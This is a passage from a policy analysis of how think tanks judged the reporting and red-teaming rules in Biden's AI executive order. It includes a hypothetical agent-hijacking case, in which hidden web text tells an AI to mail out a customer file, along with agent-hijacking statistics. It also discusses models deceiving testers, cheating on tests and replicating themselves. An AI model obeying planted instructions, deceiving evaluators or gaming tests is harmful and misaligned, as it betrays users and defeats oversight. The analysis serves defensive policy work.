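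Staff at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) were more positive about the duty. In CNAS (2023), a collection of reactions from the day of the signing, Paul Scharre, the center's executive vice president, called notification and the sharing of red-team results one of the order's "most consequential" moves. He described these steps and NIST's testing standards as vital, and expected them to ensure that companies rigorously tested the most powerful systems before release. Section 4.2(a) could not ensure that.

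Tim Fist, also of CNAS, was more cautious. He could not tell whether the government would be able to block the release of an unsafe model, but he thought the measures would at least push companies in a safer direction. CSIS saw a similar benefit. Fist added that anyone who wanted tougher regulation would probably have to wait for Congress.

The other six CNAS staff in the collection wrote about different parts of the order, such as visas and international leadership, so the support for reporting came from two people, not from CNAS as an institution. Scharre's remarks are still a useful comparison because he and the CSIS authors wrote within days of each other, and he had no more time than they did to study the text. He singled out the reporting duty for praise, while they gave it one mixed paragraph.

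### CSET on who would read the reports

In the CSET post on Section 4, staff recognized that the duty to report might be a first step toward regulation. Their only request about the reporting process was that the office receiving the reports have the resources to evaluate them, which implies that they considered the reports worth reading.

They had good reason to worry. The contact for the proposed rule worked in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security. Most of the agency's industry surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending. Judging whether a company has properly tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons takes different skills. When BIS asked for public comment, it showed particular interest in how often companies should report, how it should store the data and where to set the thresholds, but it did not list how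 officials would evaluate the answers.

The *TIME* article to which Helen Toner contributed also dealt with the uncertainties of putting the order into practice, according to CSET.

### Reporting accidents as well as plans

In its February 2024 advice to NIST, CSET also discussed reports of incidents, cases in which an AI system has caused harm or might have done so (CSET, 2024). Section 4.2(a) instead covered what a company planned, protected and tested, mostly before the public could use the model. A system of any size can cause an incident, so incident reports could pick up the risky smaller models that CSET staff expected the compute threshold to miss.

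CSET thought the United States would probably need several reporting systems at once, because each has weaknesses that another can offset. Mandatory reporting is more consistent, but it burdens companies and adapts slowly to new kinds of incident. Voluntary reporting is cheaper and more flexible, but companies may leave out embarrassing information. Citizen reporting, in which outsiders act as watchdogs, can start quickly and is good at catching new kinds of harm, but its reports are the least consistent.

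CSET wanted developers and the organizations that use their systems to track errors internally, and to be required to report only serious or novel ones to the government. In judging seriousness, officials should consider both how many people an error affects and how badly it hurts each of them. Otherwise a long-running fault that did a little harm to very many people would never count as serious.

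To make this workable, CSET was testing four factors that two other organizations had proposed: scale, scope, disproportionality and duration. It applied them to cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. In preliminary results, the factors seemed usable, but the severity of different kinds of harm, such as financial loss and physical injury, seemed hard to compare. A mandatory rule would need to address this problem, because companies have to know which errors to report.

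This advice is the closest CSET came, as an institution, to supporting a requirement that AI developers report to the government. It is not support for section 4.2(a), but it shows that CSET did not object in principle to making companies disclose dangers, provided the requirement was selective. CSET also suggested that professional associations protect whistleblowers and collect anonymous reports of AI risks, which is similar to the employee reporting channel that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy later recommended to BIS.

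CSET's most ambitious proposal was for the United States to start talks on an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year, the task force publicly names countries that enforce the standards poorly. It monitors countries on its grey list more closely while they fix their problems. Its members apply stricter checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on its black list.

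CSET's version would list companies as well as countries. Questionable conduct would put them on the grey list, and a documented history of unsafe behavior and a refusal to change would put them on the black list. The comment does not specify what members would do to a blacklisted company. Blacklisting is a serious threat in finance because banks can make transactions slow and expensive. An AI body might restrict access to chips or cloud computing, but governments would first have to agree to this. The lists would also need evidence, and the reports Biden's order required would have been hard to use because the Defense Production Act keeps them confidential.

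### A target for hackers

Reports that officials keep secret can still be stolen. Brookings' *How the White House’s AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) argues that the order would have the government build databases that foreign spies would badly want. A description of how a company protects its model weights would also show spies how to get past that protection. The essay compares this to a jewelry store, which is safer when thieves have to guess at its defenses. A list of large computing clusters would show an enemy which machines to attack in a war.

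According to the essay, officials probably could not keep such data safe. In the mid-2010s, hackers took information on tens of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that handles federal employment. In the essay's view, Commerce should therefore assume that foreign governments will steal whatever it collects, and ask only for very general information.

The confidentiality rules in the Defense Production Act do little to protect the reported information from hackers, because they restrain only officials. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. CSET had made a related point to NIST, recommending access controls and good cybersecurity for red-teaming records such as logs of prompts and responses.

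A better reply is that descriptions of security measures are more dangerous to collect than a list of computing clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. A foreign intelligence service could find most such clusters without Commerce's list, though the list would save it work and add the exact computing power. But it could not easily get the descriptions of security measures without Commerce's records.

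The essay also claims that the government has no inherent need for such detailed information, whereas tax authorities cannot do their job without tax records. BIS disagreed most with this claim. A company with poor security may lose its weights to a foreign government whether or not it files a report, and officials who know nothing about its security cannot warn it. General reports would reduce the damage from a leak but give the receiving office less to evaluate, which was the CSET staff's main concern. As a compromise, companies could send short summaries and let officials inspect the details on site. Section 705 would have allowed this because it includes a power to inspect records and premises.

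The essay also raised the question of whether a company that does five test runs before the final training run should add up the operations in all six. BIS's proposed rule at least partly answered this, because it applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, which implies that each run counts separately. Under the proposal, companies would also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

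The risk of theft also applies to voluntary reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same warning about the voluntary framework in Trump's order of June 2026, under which federal systems may again hold sensitive details of advanced models. It adds that a voluntary scheme may have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

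## Red-teaming in the order and in the centers' analysis

Developers had to send Commerce the results of red-teaming tests, so the value of those results depended on what companies did under that name. The order, as published in the Federal Register, defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often done under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Under that definition, dedicated teams usually do the work by acting as an opponent would, looking for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations and ways to misuse the system.

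The definition describes common practice and sets almost no minimum standard. Two employees typing hostile questions into a chatbot for an afternoon arguably meet it, as do fifty outside specialists attacking the finished product for six months. The definition does not specify who should choose the tests, how much access the testers need or how to judge whether a model did well.

The order's definition of red-teaming also covered more than the reporting duty did. It defined red-teaming as testing to find flaws in AI systems, which included any software, hardware or application that used AI. A model was only one component of such a system. Section 4.2, however, required red-teaming results only for the model, so a developer could apparently comply by testing the model alone and reporting the result, even if customers would only ever use the model inside a larger product.

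The order left the details of red-teaming to NIST. Section 4.1 required the agency to write guidelines, "including appropriate procedures and processes," that would enable developers to red-team their models, except where the AI was part of a national security system. NIST was also to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help provide testbeds, which are facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable tests. The Energy Department also had to build tools for checking whether a model's output could create nuclear, chemical, biological or similar threats. These tools had to work on models somewhat more capable than those available at the time.

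### CSIS on red-teaming as a stress test

In the CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank called red-teaming a major element of the order and explained it as stress-testing programs for "potential holes or safety oversights." That is a fair summary for a general reader, but it leaves out that a red team acts like an opponent who wants the system to fail.

CSIS quoted a sentence, apparently from the fact sheet, that said companies must share the results of "all red-team safety tests." The order itself required less, so CSIS was assessing a broader duty than the one companies faced. At first, companies had to report only the results of tests for the dangers on the order's interim list. A company that had tested its chatbot for discriminatory answers would have had to report the results under the wording CSIS quoted, but not under the interim list.

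They expected that the duty would make developers weigh the effects of their products, but did not explain how. Presumably a company that knows officials will read its results has a reason to fix faults first, and employees who want more testing gain an argument for it. But the duty could also discourage testing, since the interim rules covered only tests that a company had run, and the easiest way to avoid reporting faults was not to test for them. A common list of tests that every developer was expected to run would have made this harder. NIST's guidance might have supplied one, but the commentary does not mention NIST. It notes that the G7's process on AI, which produced a code of conduct on the day of the signing, also called for red-teaming.

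### CSET before the order

In the CSET article *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, CSET analyst Jessica Ji had already considered what such tests should contain. The article discusses an event from August 2023 and never mentions the order, which suggests that Ji wrote it before the signing. It identifies a problem that Biden's provision later had, though it does not assess the provision itself.

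The White House co-hosted the event, a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people typed prompts to try to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by confidently stating a wrong answer to a math problem or revealing a fake credit card number. Ji thought that the competition, along with publicity about expert "red teams" testing models such as GPT-4, had led people to equate red-teaming with writing clever prompts.

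AI developers took the term "red team" from cybersecurity, where it means a group that tries to break into a network or building as a real attacker would. Ji argued that prompt-writing is closer to ordinary stress-testing of software, a comparison CSIS later used. Prompt-writing also leaves out AI systems that do not take instructions in plain language. Her main objection was that prompt tests mostly cover safety, meaning the harm a model does through misuse or malfunction, and do too little to test security, meaning its defense against attackers. An attacker can copy the model and remove its controls, corrupt its training data, or extract private data through a plugin, an add-on that links a chatbot to another service.

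Some companies already tested more widely. Google's red team practiced stealing models and planting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave as the attacker chooses. Nvidia's team looked at the whole development process and rehearsed failures in tabletop exercises. Ji doubted that smaller developers had the money or the security experts to do the same. She warned regulators that requiring red-teaming without agreeing on what it meant would leave the requirement "wide open for interpretation."

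The order's definition of red-teaming uses the words "vulnerabilities" and "system," which leave room for the security tests Ji wanted, but the flaws it lists as examples are mostly the kind that prompts reveal. The order addressed theft elsewhere, by requiring companies to describe how they protected their models, but no provision required a red team to try stealing one. Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), found the order's account of red-teaming "strikingly vague." The leading developers may have agreed, since their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had also complained that the term was unclear. The Forum described red-teaming as a search for flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in a model's outputs.

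### What CSET asked NIST for

CSET's formal comment to the government in February 2024 repeats much of Ji's argument, and CSET lists her article among the works the comment draws on.

In the comment, CSET asked for adversarial tests at four levels: the model, the system around it, the interaction between user and machine, and the setting in which an organization uses it. It wanted testers to prioritize weaknesses in systems and deployments, especially where federal agencies might use the AI, because researchers understood those weaknesses less well. A model may behave differently once a developer has built it into other software and given it privileges such as access to files.

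CSET also distinguished three kinds of red team:

- the developer's own employees design and carry out the tests;
- the developer designs the tests, perhaps with outside advice, and outside experts carry them out;
- an independent organization designs, runs and oversees everything, and the developer only provides access.

It recommended using all three for foundation models, frontier models and safety-critical systems. The comment does not explain why one would not be enough, but some reasons are clear. Employees know a model best and can inspect its internals, but their employer wants to sell it. Outside experts bring skills the company lacks, but in the second arrangement the company still decides what they look for. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), published days before the order, adds that people who built a system are poorly placed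 to find failures they did not expect.

The recommendation for independent teams goes well beyond the order, which defined red-teaming as testing often done in collaboration with the developer. Independent testing also poses the problems of who pays the testers and who checks that they are competent. CSET raised a related issue elsewhere in the comment, suggesting that a neutral research body study how to use accreditation organizations and whether they had the right incentives and skills to judge compliance with AI standards.

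Who should do the testing also depends on the risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, CSET thought it might be useful to include specialists who could judge whether a model's answer would help a non-expert build a weapon or only someone who already had expert knowledge. In fields such as nuclear security, that judgment may require classified information that few people outside the government have. For discriminatory outputs, CSET wanted members of the affected groups to take part, and acknowledged that training them would take work. It also suggested building testbeds for red-teaming foundation models, so that researchers could keep studying the models as they improved.

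IAPS (2024) sought similar clarity in its own reply to NIST, asking the agency to define and distinguish between the different types of red-teaming.

### What NIST wrote

NIST says it began with two testing programs, a challenge on generative AI in April 2024 and a program called ARIA in May. On 26 July, its deadline, it released Dioptra, free software that measures how certain attacks degrade an AI system. The same day, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, released a first draft of the guidance most relevant to the frontier-safety provisions.

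A second draft followed on 15 January 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). Trump revoked the order five days later, when the public still had until 15 March to comment. No final version seems to have appeared. Biden's timetable had allowed for about six months of reporting without final official guidance, but that period had lasted almost a year when Trump revoked the order.

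The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is much more precise than the order. It separates two questions that people often combine under the word "red-teaming." Under the draft, developers should first measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, then use red-teaming only to find out whether an attacker could get past the safeguards that keep users from that ability.

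For the second question, the institute recommended giving the red team a defined goal and a measure of success. The team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If the team has less time or money than the attackers it imitates, the developer should compensate, for instance by granting extra access or splitting a hard task into easier parts. The developer should also consider waiving terms of service and legal liability that might deter testers.

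Several of these ideas match CSET's. The institute suggested testing a model without its safeguards, with them, and inside a larger product, and it listed independence from the developer among the qualities to look for in a red team. CSET had gone further, recommending a fully independent team in addition to the others. Many organizations had advised NIST, so the resemblance does not prove that CSET influenced the draft. The guidelines were voluntary and covered deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, not accidents or most ordinary data theft.

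### A model that passes its tests and then leaks

A hypothetical example shows why CSET repeatedly discussed the system around the model. Suppose a company builds a chatbot model and asks a red team to try to make it reveal private data. The testers write 1,000 prompts without success, and the company accurately reports 1,000 attempts and no leaks.

An insurance firm then connects the model to its employees' email and to the web so that it can answer messages and look things up. An employee asks it to summarize a web page. The page's owner has hidden text there telling any AI that reads it to find the latest customer file in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the page's text as one stream of words, and it may follow the hidden instruction. If it does, it sends the file and the employee still sees an ordinary summary.

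This is a case of *agent hijacking*. An AI agent is a model that can act through other software. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a set of tests for hijacking, describes it as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may read. Ji had warned in 2023 about theft through plugins, and CSET told NIST in a comment that a model with access to sensitive data might leak it "in certain contexts." NIST later noted in its guidance on generative AI that access control is often inconsistent or insufficient for content passing through plugins.

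The 1,000 prompts could not have exposed the weakness because, during the test, the model had no mailbox to search and no way to send a file, and only the testers wrote its input. CSET did not define its four levels of testing in detail, but on a natural reading they would have worked as follows.

| Level | What testers would try | What they could find |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ask the model for private data | No leak, because it has no customer files |
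| System | Hide instructions in web pages and emails | The model obeys them |
| User and machine | Watch employees work with the assistant | It sends files without asking for approval |
| Deployment | Attack the assistant on the firm's own network | The network lets it send data to any address |

Under the order, the government would have received at most the first of these results. The insurance firm created the dangerous combination, but it would not have had to report it, because section 4.2 applied only to developers of models and owners of large clusters. The interim list included the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events. A careful developer might have tested such tools before release, but could not have tested every mailbox and network that its customers would later connect.

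### What a red team cannot prove

Even for the model by itself, testers who see 1,000 attacks fail cannot confidently rule out a leak rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 leaks in a million similar attempts. If every prompt had an independent 0.3 percent chance of causing a leak, the testers would still see no leaks in 1,000 prompts about 5 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that real attackers use the same sorts of prompts as the testers, but a clever attacker will look for something the testers missed.

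CSET staff argued in an early 2025 blog post that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. The post drew on a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. CSET staff described a red-teaming result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and complained that people treat it as a guarantee. When a company announces that it will red-team a model for safety, many people take this as a promise that the model will be safe.

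They added that the choice of tests is subjective. A company has to guess what harm its model might do before it can decide whom to hire and what they should try, so dangers nobody imagined go untested. To make results easier to compare, they suggested testing each model with and without its safeguards. They also proposed measuring the *edit distance* between prompts that defeat different versions of a model, which is the number of changes needed to turn one prompt into another. This would give researchers a number, but it is a doubtful measure of security because an attacker can paste in a page of text in a second and may need days to find the one word that matters.

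The second problem was scope. Whether a language model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how the hacker uses the model and the network under attack, and a test of the model alone cannot reproduce that network. CSET staff recommended testing whole systems, including the outside services that exchange data with a model, such as a search engine or a weather app. They also recommended repeating the tests over time and releasing models to small groups first, as software companies do with new features, to learn how people use the models. Another suggestion was to define the few things a model may do, instead of the usual long list of things it may not do.

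The staff also observed that discussions of red-teaming often leave out specialized scientific models, and that some red-teaming methods do not suit these models or have not been tried on them. They did not spell out the problem this creates for the order, which set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers of such models might have had to report the results of a kind of test that barely existed for those models.

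Companies also disclose little about how they test. CSET staff found this understandable, because the details can help attackers and competitors, but said the secrecy keeps the field from learning which methods work. They wanted outsiders to be able to assess a red-teaming exercise, and thought NIST should publish a list of best practices or at least continue to bring experts together to agree on some.

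The staff were less sure how to give companies a reason to test well. Making developers legally liable for harm might encourage careful testing, but the harm from a model's outputs is hard to quantify, and liability would not necessarily make companies more open. Regulation was another option, but attempts to regulate AI had met strong resistance in 2024, so the staff thought narrower rules might stand a better chance, such as rules to protect children or stop sexual images made without consent.

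### Support for testing, criticism of the rule

CSET's comment to NIST offered criticism and a remedy, but it also supported the provision. NIST had asked how to write the guidance, so CSET had little reason to say whether the guidance was a good idea. But it proposed more levels of testing, more kinds of testers and new facilities, all of which would have made red-teaming more demanding. That advice suggests CSET wanted the provision to succeed. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli took a similar position a week later in *Red Teaming AI* (2024), welcoming the order's attention to red-teaming but warning that its value would depend on the details.

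This support extends to NIST's task in section 4.1. None of the three CSET texts defends the duty in section 4.2 to give the results to the government. The omission is most telling in the 2025 post, which CSET staff wrote after Trump had abolished that duty. They argued that red-teaming would remain important whatever the new administration did, and pointed out that companies did not have to be open about their testing. They did not mention that an order requiring some disclosure had just been repealed, and did not propose restoring it.

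Their argument about proof nevertheless partly supports the reporting duty. If a red team finds that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, that is solid evidence, and officials have good reason to want it. They learn much less when the team finds nothing, so a law that let companies release any model with a clean result would rest on the weaker kind of evidence. Biden's order collected results without making release depend on them. This made it look weak as regulation, but it also meant that the most serious objection to red-teaming did not apply to it.

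CSIS described red-teaming briefly and made one favorable prediction, that developers would take more care. It proposed no changes to the tests and raised no doubts about what the results could prove, so its prediction assumes that the tests would give developers reliable information.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly strengthened CSET's doubts. When the U.S. AI Safety Institute tried to hijack AI agents, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Repetition matters because a model's answers vary and a real attacker can keep trying. A developer that tested each attack once could therefore honestly report 57 percent and still considerably understate the danger.

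In January 2026, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." CAISI was discussing benchmarks, in which software gives a model fixed tasks and scores the results. Red-teaming relies more on the testers' skill and imagination, so its results are probably even harder to reproduce.

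Models can also cheat on tests of agents, a problem that CAISI has described but the CSET texts do not discuss. A model cheats when it earns a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by looking up the answer. CSET staff had worried about testers overlooking a weakness, but even a careful tester may misjudge what a cheating model can do unless someone also reads the record of how it reached its score.

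Some of the remedies CSET favored have made progress. In a pilot of its ARIA program, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, using both expert judgments and ordinary testers' impressions. That is close to what CSET staff proposed when they suggested supplementing red-teaming with early releases to users. CAISI has also worked with the British government's AI Security Institute, the company Gray Swan and several leading developers to study a large public contest in which participants attacked AI agents, as described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The DEF CON contest that Ji criticized had tested chatbots through prompts alone, whereas the newer one tested models that act through other software, which is where the leak in the insurance example occurred.

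CAISI now also runs its own tests. Slides from NIST (2026) list evaluations of dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and of how well leading models withstand new attacks on agents. A government laboratory that chooses its own tests comes close to the independent red team CSET had recommended, if developers give it access to models before release. CyberScoop reported that Trump's June 2026 order keeps that cooperation largely voluntary.

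## Which dangers the centers thought the order should cover

Red teams mostly find the dangers they look for, so it matters which ones Biden's drafters named. Their two lists differ more than one might expect. The definition of a dual-use foundation model gives three examples, and section 4.2 has the interim list for early test reports.

### What the order named

One example in the White House text is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A chatbot that only repeats information from a library book or saves a trained virologist some time would not fit this description. Another example is a model that automatically finds and exploits software flaws across a wide range of targets.

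The remaining example is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." The drafters did not specify who would be evading control. A person could use a model to hide something from a supervisor, but the more natural reading is that the model itself escapes control. It might deceive its developers by behaving well when it detects a test and differently afterward. It might also obfuscate by writing code too tangled for human reviewers to understand.

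Only the interim list includes "the possibility for self-replication or propagation," meaning that a model makes working copies of itself. To do this, it would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, pay for access to it or break in, and start the copy. If the developer then switched off the original, the copies could keep running.

| Danger | In the definition | On the interim list |
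|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Evading human control by deception | Yes | No |
| Using software or tools to influence events | No | Yes |
| Self-replication | No | Yes |

The interim list omits deception, so a company that had caught its model deceiving testers could apparently have left this out of its early reports. NIST's guidance might not have covered deception either, since the draft from its AI Safety Institute dealt with deliberate misuse by people. If BIS had finalized its rule, it could have asked about deception under the "other information" item.

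The rest of Section 4 gives far more attention to biology and hacking than to keeping AI under human control, which is not the main subject of any of the section's eight subsections. The order directed NIST to focus on biology and hacking when developing benchmarks for harmful abilities, and assigned other agencies work on cyber defense (section 4.3) and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (section 4.4). Trump's order of June 2026 is narrower still, because officials are to designate models by their cyber abilities, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains.

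### CSIS on existential risk

In the CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank called the order "levelheaded" because it focused on "concrete problems," such as security and safety, privacy, and discrimination, and avoided phrases like "existential risk" (a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

The drafters avoided the phrase "existential risk." But people who use it about AI often have loss of control in mind, and the drafters included a version of that danger in their central definition. "Levelheaded" therefore fits the order's vocabulary better than its full contents. The three authors may have read the clause and found it sober enough, or they may not have reached it. They did not argue that extreme risks were unreal or explain why they preferred concrete problems, although agencies can act more easily on a problem they can describe.

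They complained, however, that although the order raised the risk of discrimination and AI's effects on workers, it "does not really address them," because it mostly called for studies and best practices.

They singled out biological danger, calling the order's standards for federally funded biological synthesis important. They described synthesis as an area "that many experts see as the most likely near-term risk from AI," but did not argue for that view themselves.

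In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated copy of parts of the order, Bill Drexel recalled that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned the Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI tools could greatly speed up work on biological weapons. Drexel thought it was not yet clear how true this was. Tim Fist was more certain of the danger from specialized biological models. He pointed out that someone could run a system trained to find drugs "in reverse" to look for poisons.

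### Screening orders for DNA

People at both centers welcomed section 4.4's rule on synthetic DNA. Laboratories order custom DNA strands from manufacturers. Someone with an AI-generated design for a pathogen still needs its DNA made, so the purchase is a good moment to catch it. Manufacturers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones, check who the customer is, or do both.

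Such screening had been voluntary in the United States, CSET staff explained in the DNA post of their *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* series. Biden's order required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screened. The staff were "particularly excited" about this, because experts had recommended mandatory screening for nearly two decades. But they noted that a lone attacker who takes no federal money could buy elsewhere, and that only legislation could make screening universal. The CSIS authors noticed the same limit, but followed it with a remark on the need for international cooperation rather than a call for a law.

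CSET staff distinguished chatbots, which might help an attacker gather information and plan, from biological design tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. A design tool might help an attacker evade the screening by altering a dangerous sequence just enough that it no longer matches the list. The staff therefore asked how officials would choose and update the listed sequences. They also asked whether the rule would cover benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

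In June 2024 CSET held a webinar on the first 180 days of these provisions. According to CSET's summary, all three panelists wanted studies of biological risk to compare what people can do with and without AI tools. This is the right way to test whether AI lowers barriers for non-experts, as the order put it. If half of a group of novices complete a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, researchers can conclude little until they know how many would have completed it with a search engine. The panelists also agreed that it is hard to decide which sequences are dangerous, because the risk depends on what the buyer does with them. One panelist, Sarah Carter, added that companies have very little guidance on which customers have a legitimate use for a sequence.

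Screening remained federal policy after the repeal. In May 2025, a new executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. Trump's AI Action Plan also recognized screening as a key security measure, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The policy site Legis1 reported that, as of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether officials had revised the framework. CSET also remained interested in screening. In April 2025, Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram, who had both taken part in the webinar, published an op-ed on its difficulties, which CSET's *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA* (2025) summarizes.

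All this enthusiasm is for DNA screening, which falls outside the order's frontier-safety provisions. Screening places no duty on AI developers and works the same way whether the buyer got the sequence from an AI model or from a journal. CSET staff described the lower compute threshold for biological models in their DNA post without recommending it.

### CSET's request for a wider view

In their post on Section 4, CSET staff called the section's focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity "vital," but argued that the government should collect information about the widest variety of risks so that it could spot new threats early. They wrote that recent attention had gone to chatbots that might help a terrorist build a biological weapon, but that the risks of AI "are much more diverse than just these threats that might go boom."

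The post does not list the other risks. CSET did have a scheme for sorting them, which Hoffmann and Frase (2023) had introduced that July in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. CSET's definition of AI harm has four components: an AI system, an entity that suffers, the harm or potential harm, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behavior. The entity need not be a person. *Understanding AI Harms*, CSET's short version for policymakers, also mentions harm to the environment, property, infrastructure and social structure.

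The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable and verifiable, such as an injury in a crash. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly or has no physical effect, such as when a system reveals private information. CSET applied the framework to the order in its February 2024 comment to NIST. It listed categories of harm that include financial loss, biased treatment, detrimental content, and violations of civil rights or democratic norms (CSET).

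Most of these dangers would not make a system a dual-use foundation model. An unfair hiring program may harm thousands of applicants and still fall far short of the serious risk the definition requires. But later sections of the order covered discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. The staff's complaint is therefore a fairer criticism of Section 4, and of the public debate at the time, than it would be of the order as a whole.

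Collecting evidence of harm also favors common harms over catastrophes that have never happened and so have left no records. CSET's framework partly corrects for this by counting potential harm too, separately from harm that has occurred. CSET also suggested that NIST run an online portal where companies could report large jumps in AI abilities and problems that existing guidance did not cover. Such a portal might have alerted officials to dangers nobody had listed. CSET has continued to study past cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew lessons from recorded incidents, whose number had surged, and suggested that current prevention methods may be falling short.

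Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick also wanted a wider view, one that included the people who use AI. CSET's *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (2023), a summary of their TIME article, presents it as a case for rules that reach beyond major companies and government users. Probasco and Murdick observed that the American military entrusts powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of service members, most of them under 30, and manages the risk by regulating the technology, the users and their units. Sailors have to pass courses and examinations before they may steer a ship, and an aircraft carrier and its pilots have to qualify together. Even an officer with authority to fire needs the captain's permission to launch certain weapons.

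Probasco and Murdick proposed something similar for potentially dangerous AI systems. Users would need vetting and training, and organizations would need their own qualifications for systems that perform critical functions. Someone who used AI to design biological agents might need a personal identification number, like a driver's license number, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse. As a start, they wanted trusted organizations to collect and analyze incidents of AI harm.

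They admitted that licenses could shut people out, create bureaucracy and differ from place to place, and that they might slow determined criminals without stopping them. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also run it without showing a license. The proposal suits the dangers they described, such as impersonation, stalking, and a lawyer who trusts ChatGPT to write a legal brief. It would help less against a model that deceived its user, because qualified people can be fooled too.

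### The missing clause about human control

CSET's post on Section 4 quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but leaves out the three examples that follow, which cover weapons, hacking, and evading human control. The post mentions weapons and hacking in its summaries of other subsections, but it doesn't mention human control at all. The CSIS commentary, CSET's two posts on biosecurity, and CSET's comment to NIST mention neither human control nor self-replication. The comment to NIST says that an AI system "can intentionally cause harm," but it doesn't explain whether this means a tool built to do harm or a system acting against its developers' wishes.

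Toner came closer to the subject in an interview for *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). She said AI companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and thought the systems might be dangerous, which she called "kind of crazy." That worry could include loss of control, but she did not name any particular danger. CSET staff gave other interviews and wrote articles in the same weeks, so they may have discussed the clause elsewhere.

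People at the centers may have considered the danger too speculative to discuss. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's annotated copy, called all three examples in the definition "somewhat speculative," although he added that the best models already showed early signs of such abilities. His colleague Caleb Withers thought disagreements about how strict AI regulation should be often depended on how soon people expected acute threats. The CSIS authors preferred concrete problems, which fits this explanation. But Scharre's judgment also covered weapons and hacking, which the centers did discuss. CSET staff thought the effects of AI on biological risk were "still unclear," but they wrote about them at length.

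The format of the pieces probably explains more. The CSIS piece was short, and the sentence it quoted on the reporting duty contains none of the examples. CSET's post summarizes what agencies had to do, and the order gave them many tasks on biology and hacking but hardly any on human control. Biosecurity experts also already had a remedy in DNA screening, while the order offered no comparable measure against a deceptive model.

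Lack of space is a less convincing explanation for the omission in CSET's comment to NIST, which runs to 11 pages and discusses how to test these same models. Scharre covered all three examples in two sentences, though he was annotating the text clause by clause, which made it harder to skip one. CSET's phrase "additional areas of concern" could easily include loss of control, and CSIS's "concrete problems" could easily exclude it, but neither group specified whether it meant to include that danger.

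## Talent, competition, security and the capacity of agencies

One clause of the very long order dealt with human control. Much more of the text covered visas, cloud computing, cyber defense and the government's own use of AI. CSET had studied most of these subjects for years.

### Visas for AI researchers

*AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms*, a news report from the American Institute of Physics, describes the order's visa measures. The order told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to process visa applications faster. State also had to consider letting research scholars and science students renew their visas without leaving the country. Homeland Security had to clarify the rules for people with advanced degrees or extraordinary ability, and consider changing the H-1B program, the main visa for skilled workers, so that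 experts could more easily become permanent residents.

The Department of Labor asked the public in *Labor Certification for Permanent Employment of Foreign Workers in the United States* (2023) whether to add more technical jobs to Schedule A, a list of occupations in which employers can skip the usual test of whether an American worker is available. The order allowed 45 days for this request, but it appeared in the Federal Register after 52.

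None of these measures raised the limit on H-1B visas, which Congress sets at 85,000 new visas a year for most employers. The three CSIS authors therefore called the plan "a welcome improvement" but "not a game changer" without a higher cap. That judgment applies more to the H-1B program than to the O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability. The O-1A has no annual cap, so clearer rules could have brought in more people without action by Congress.

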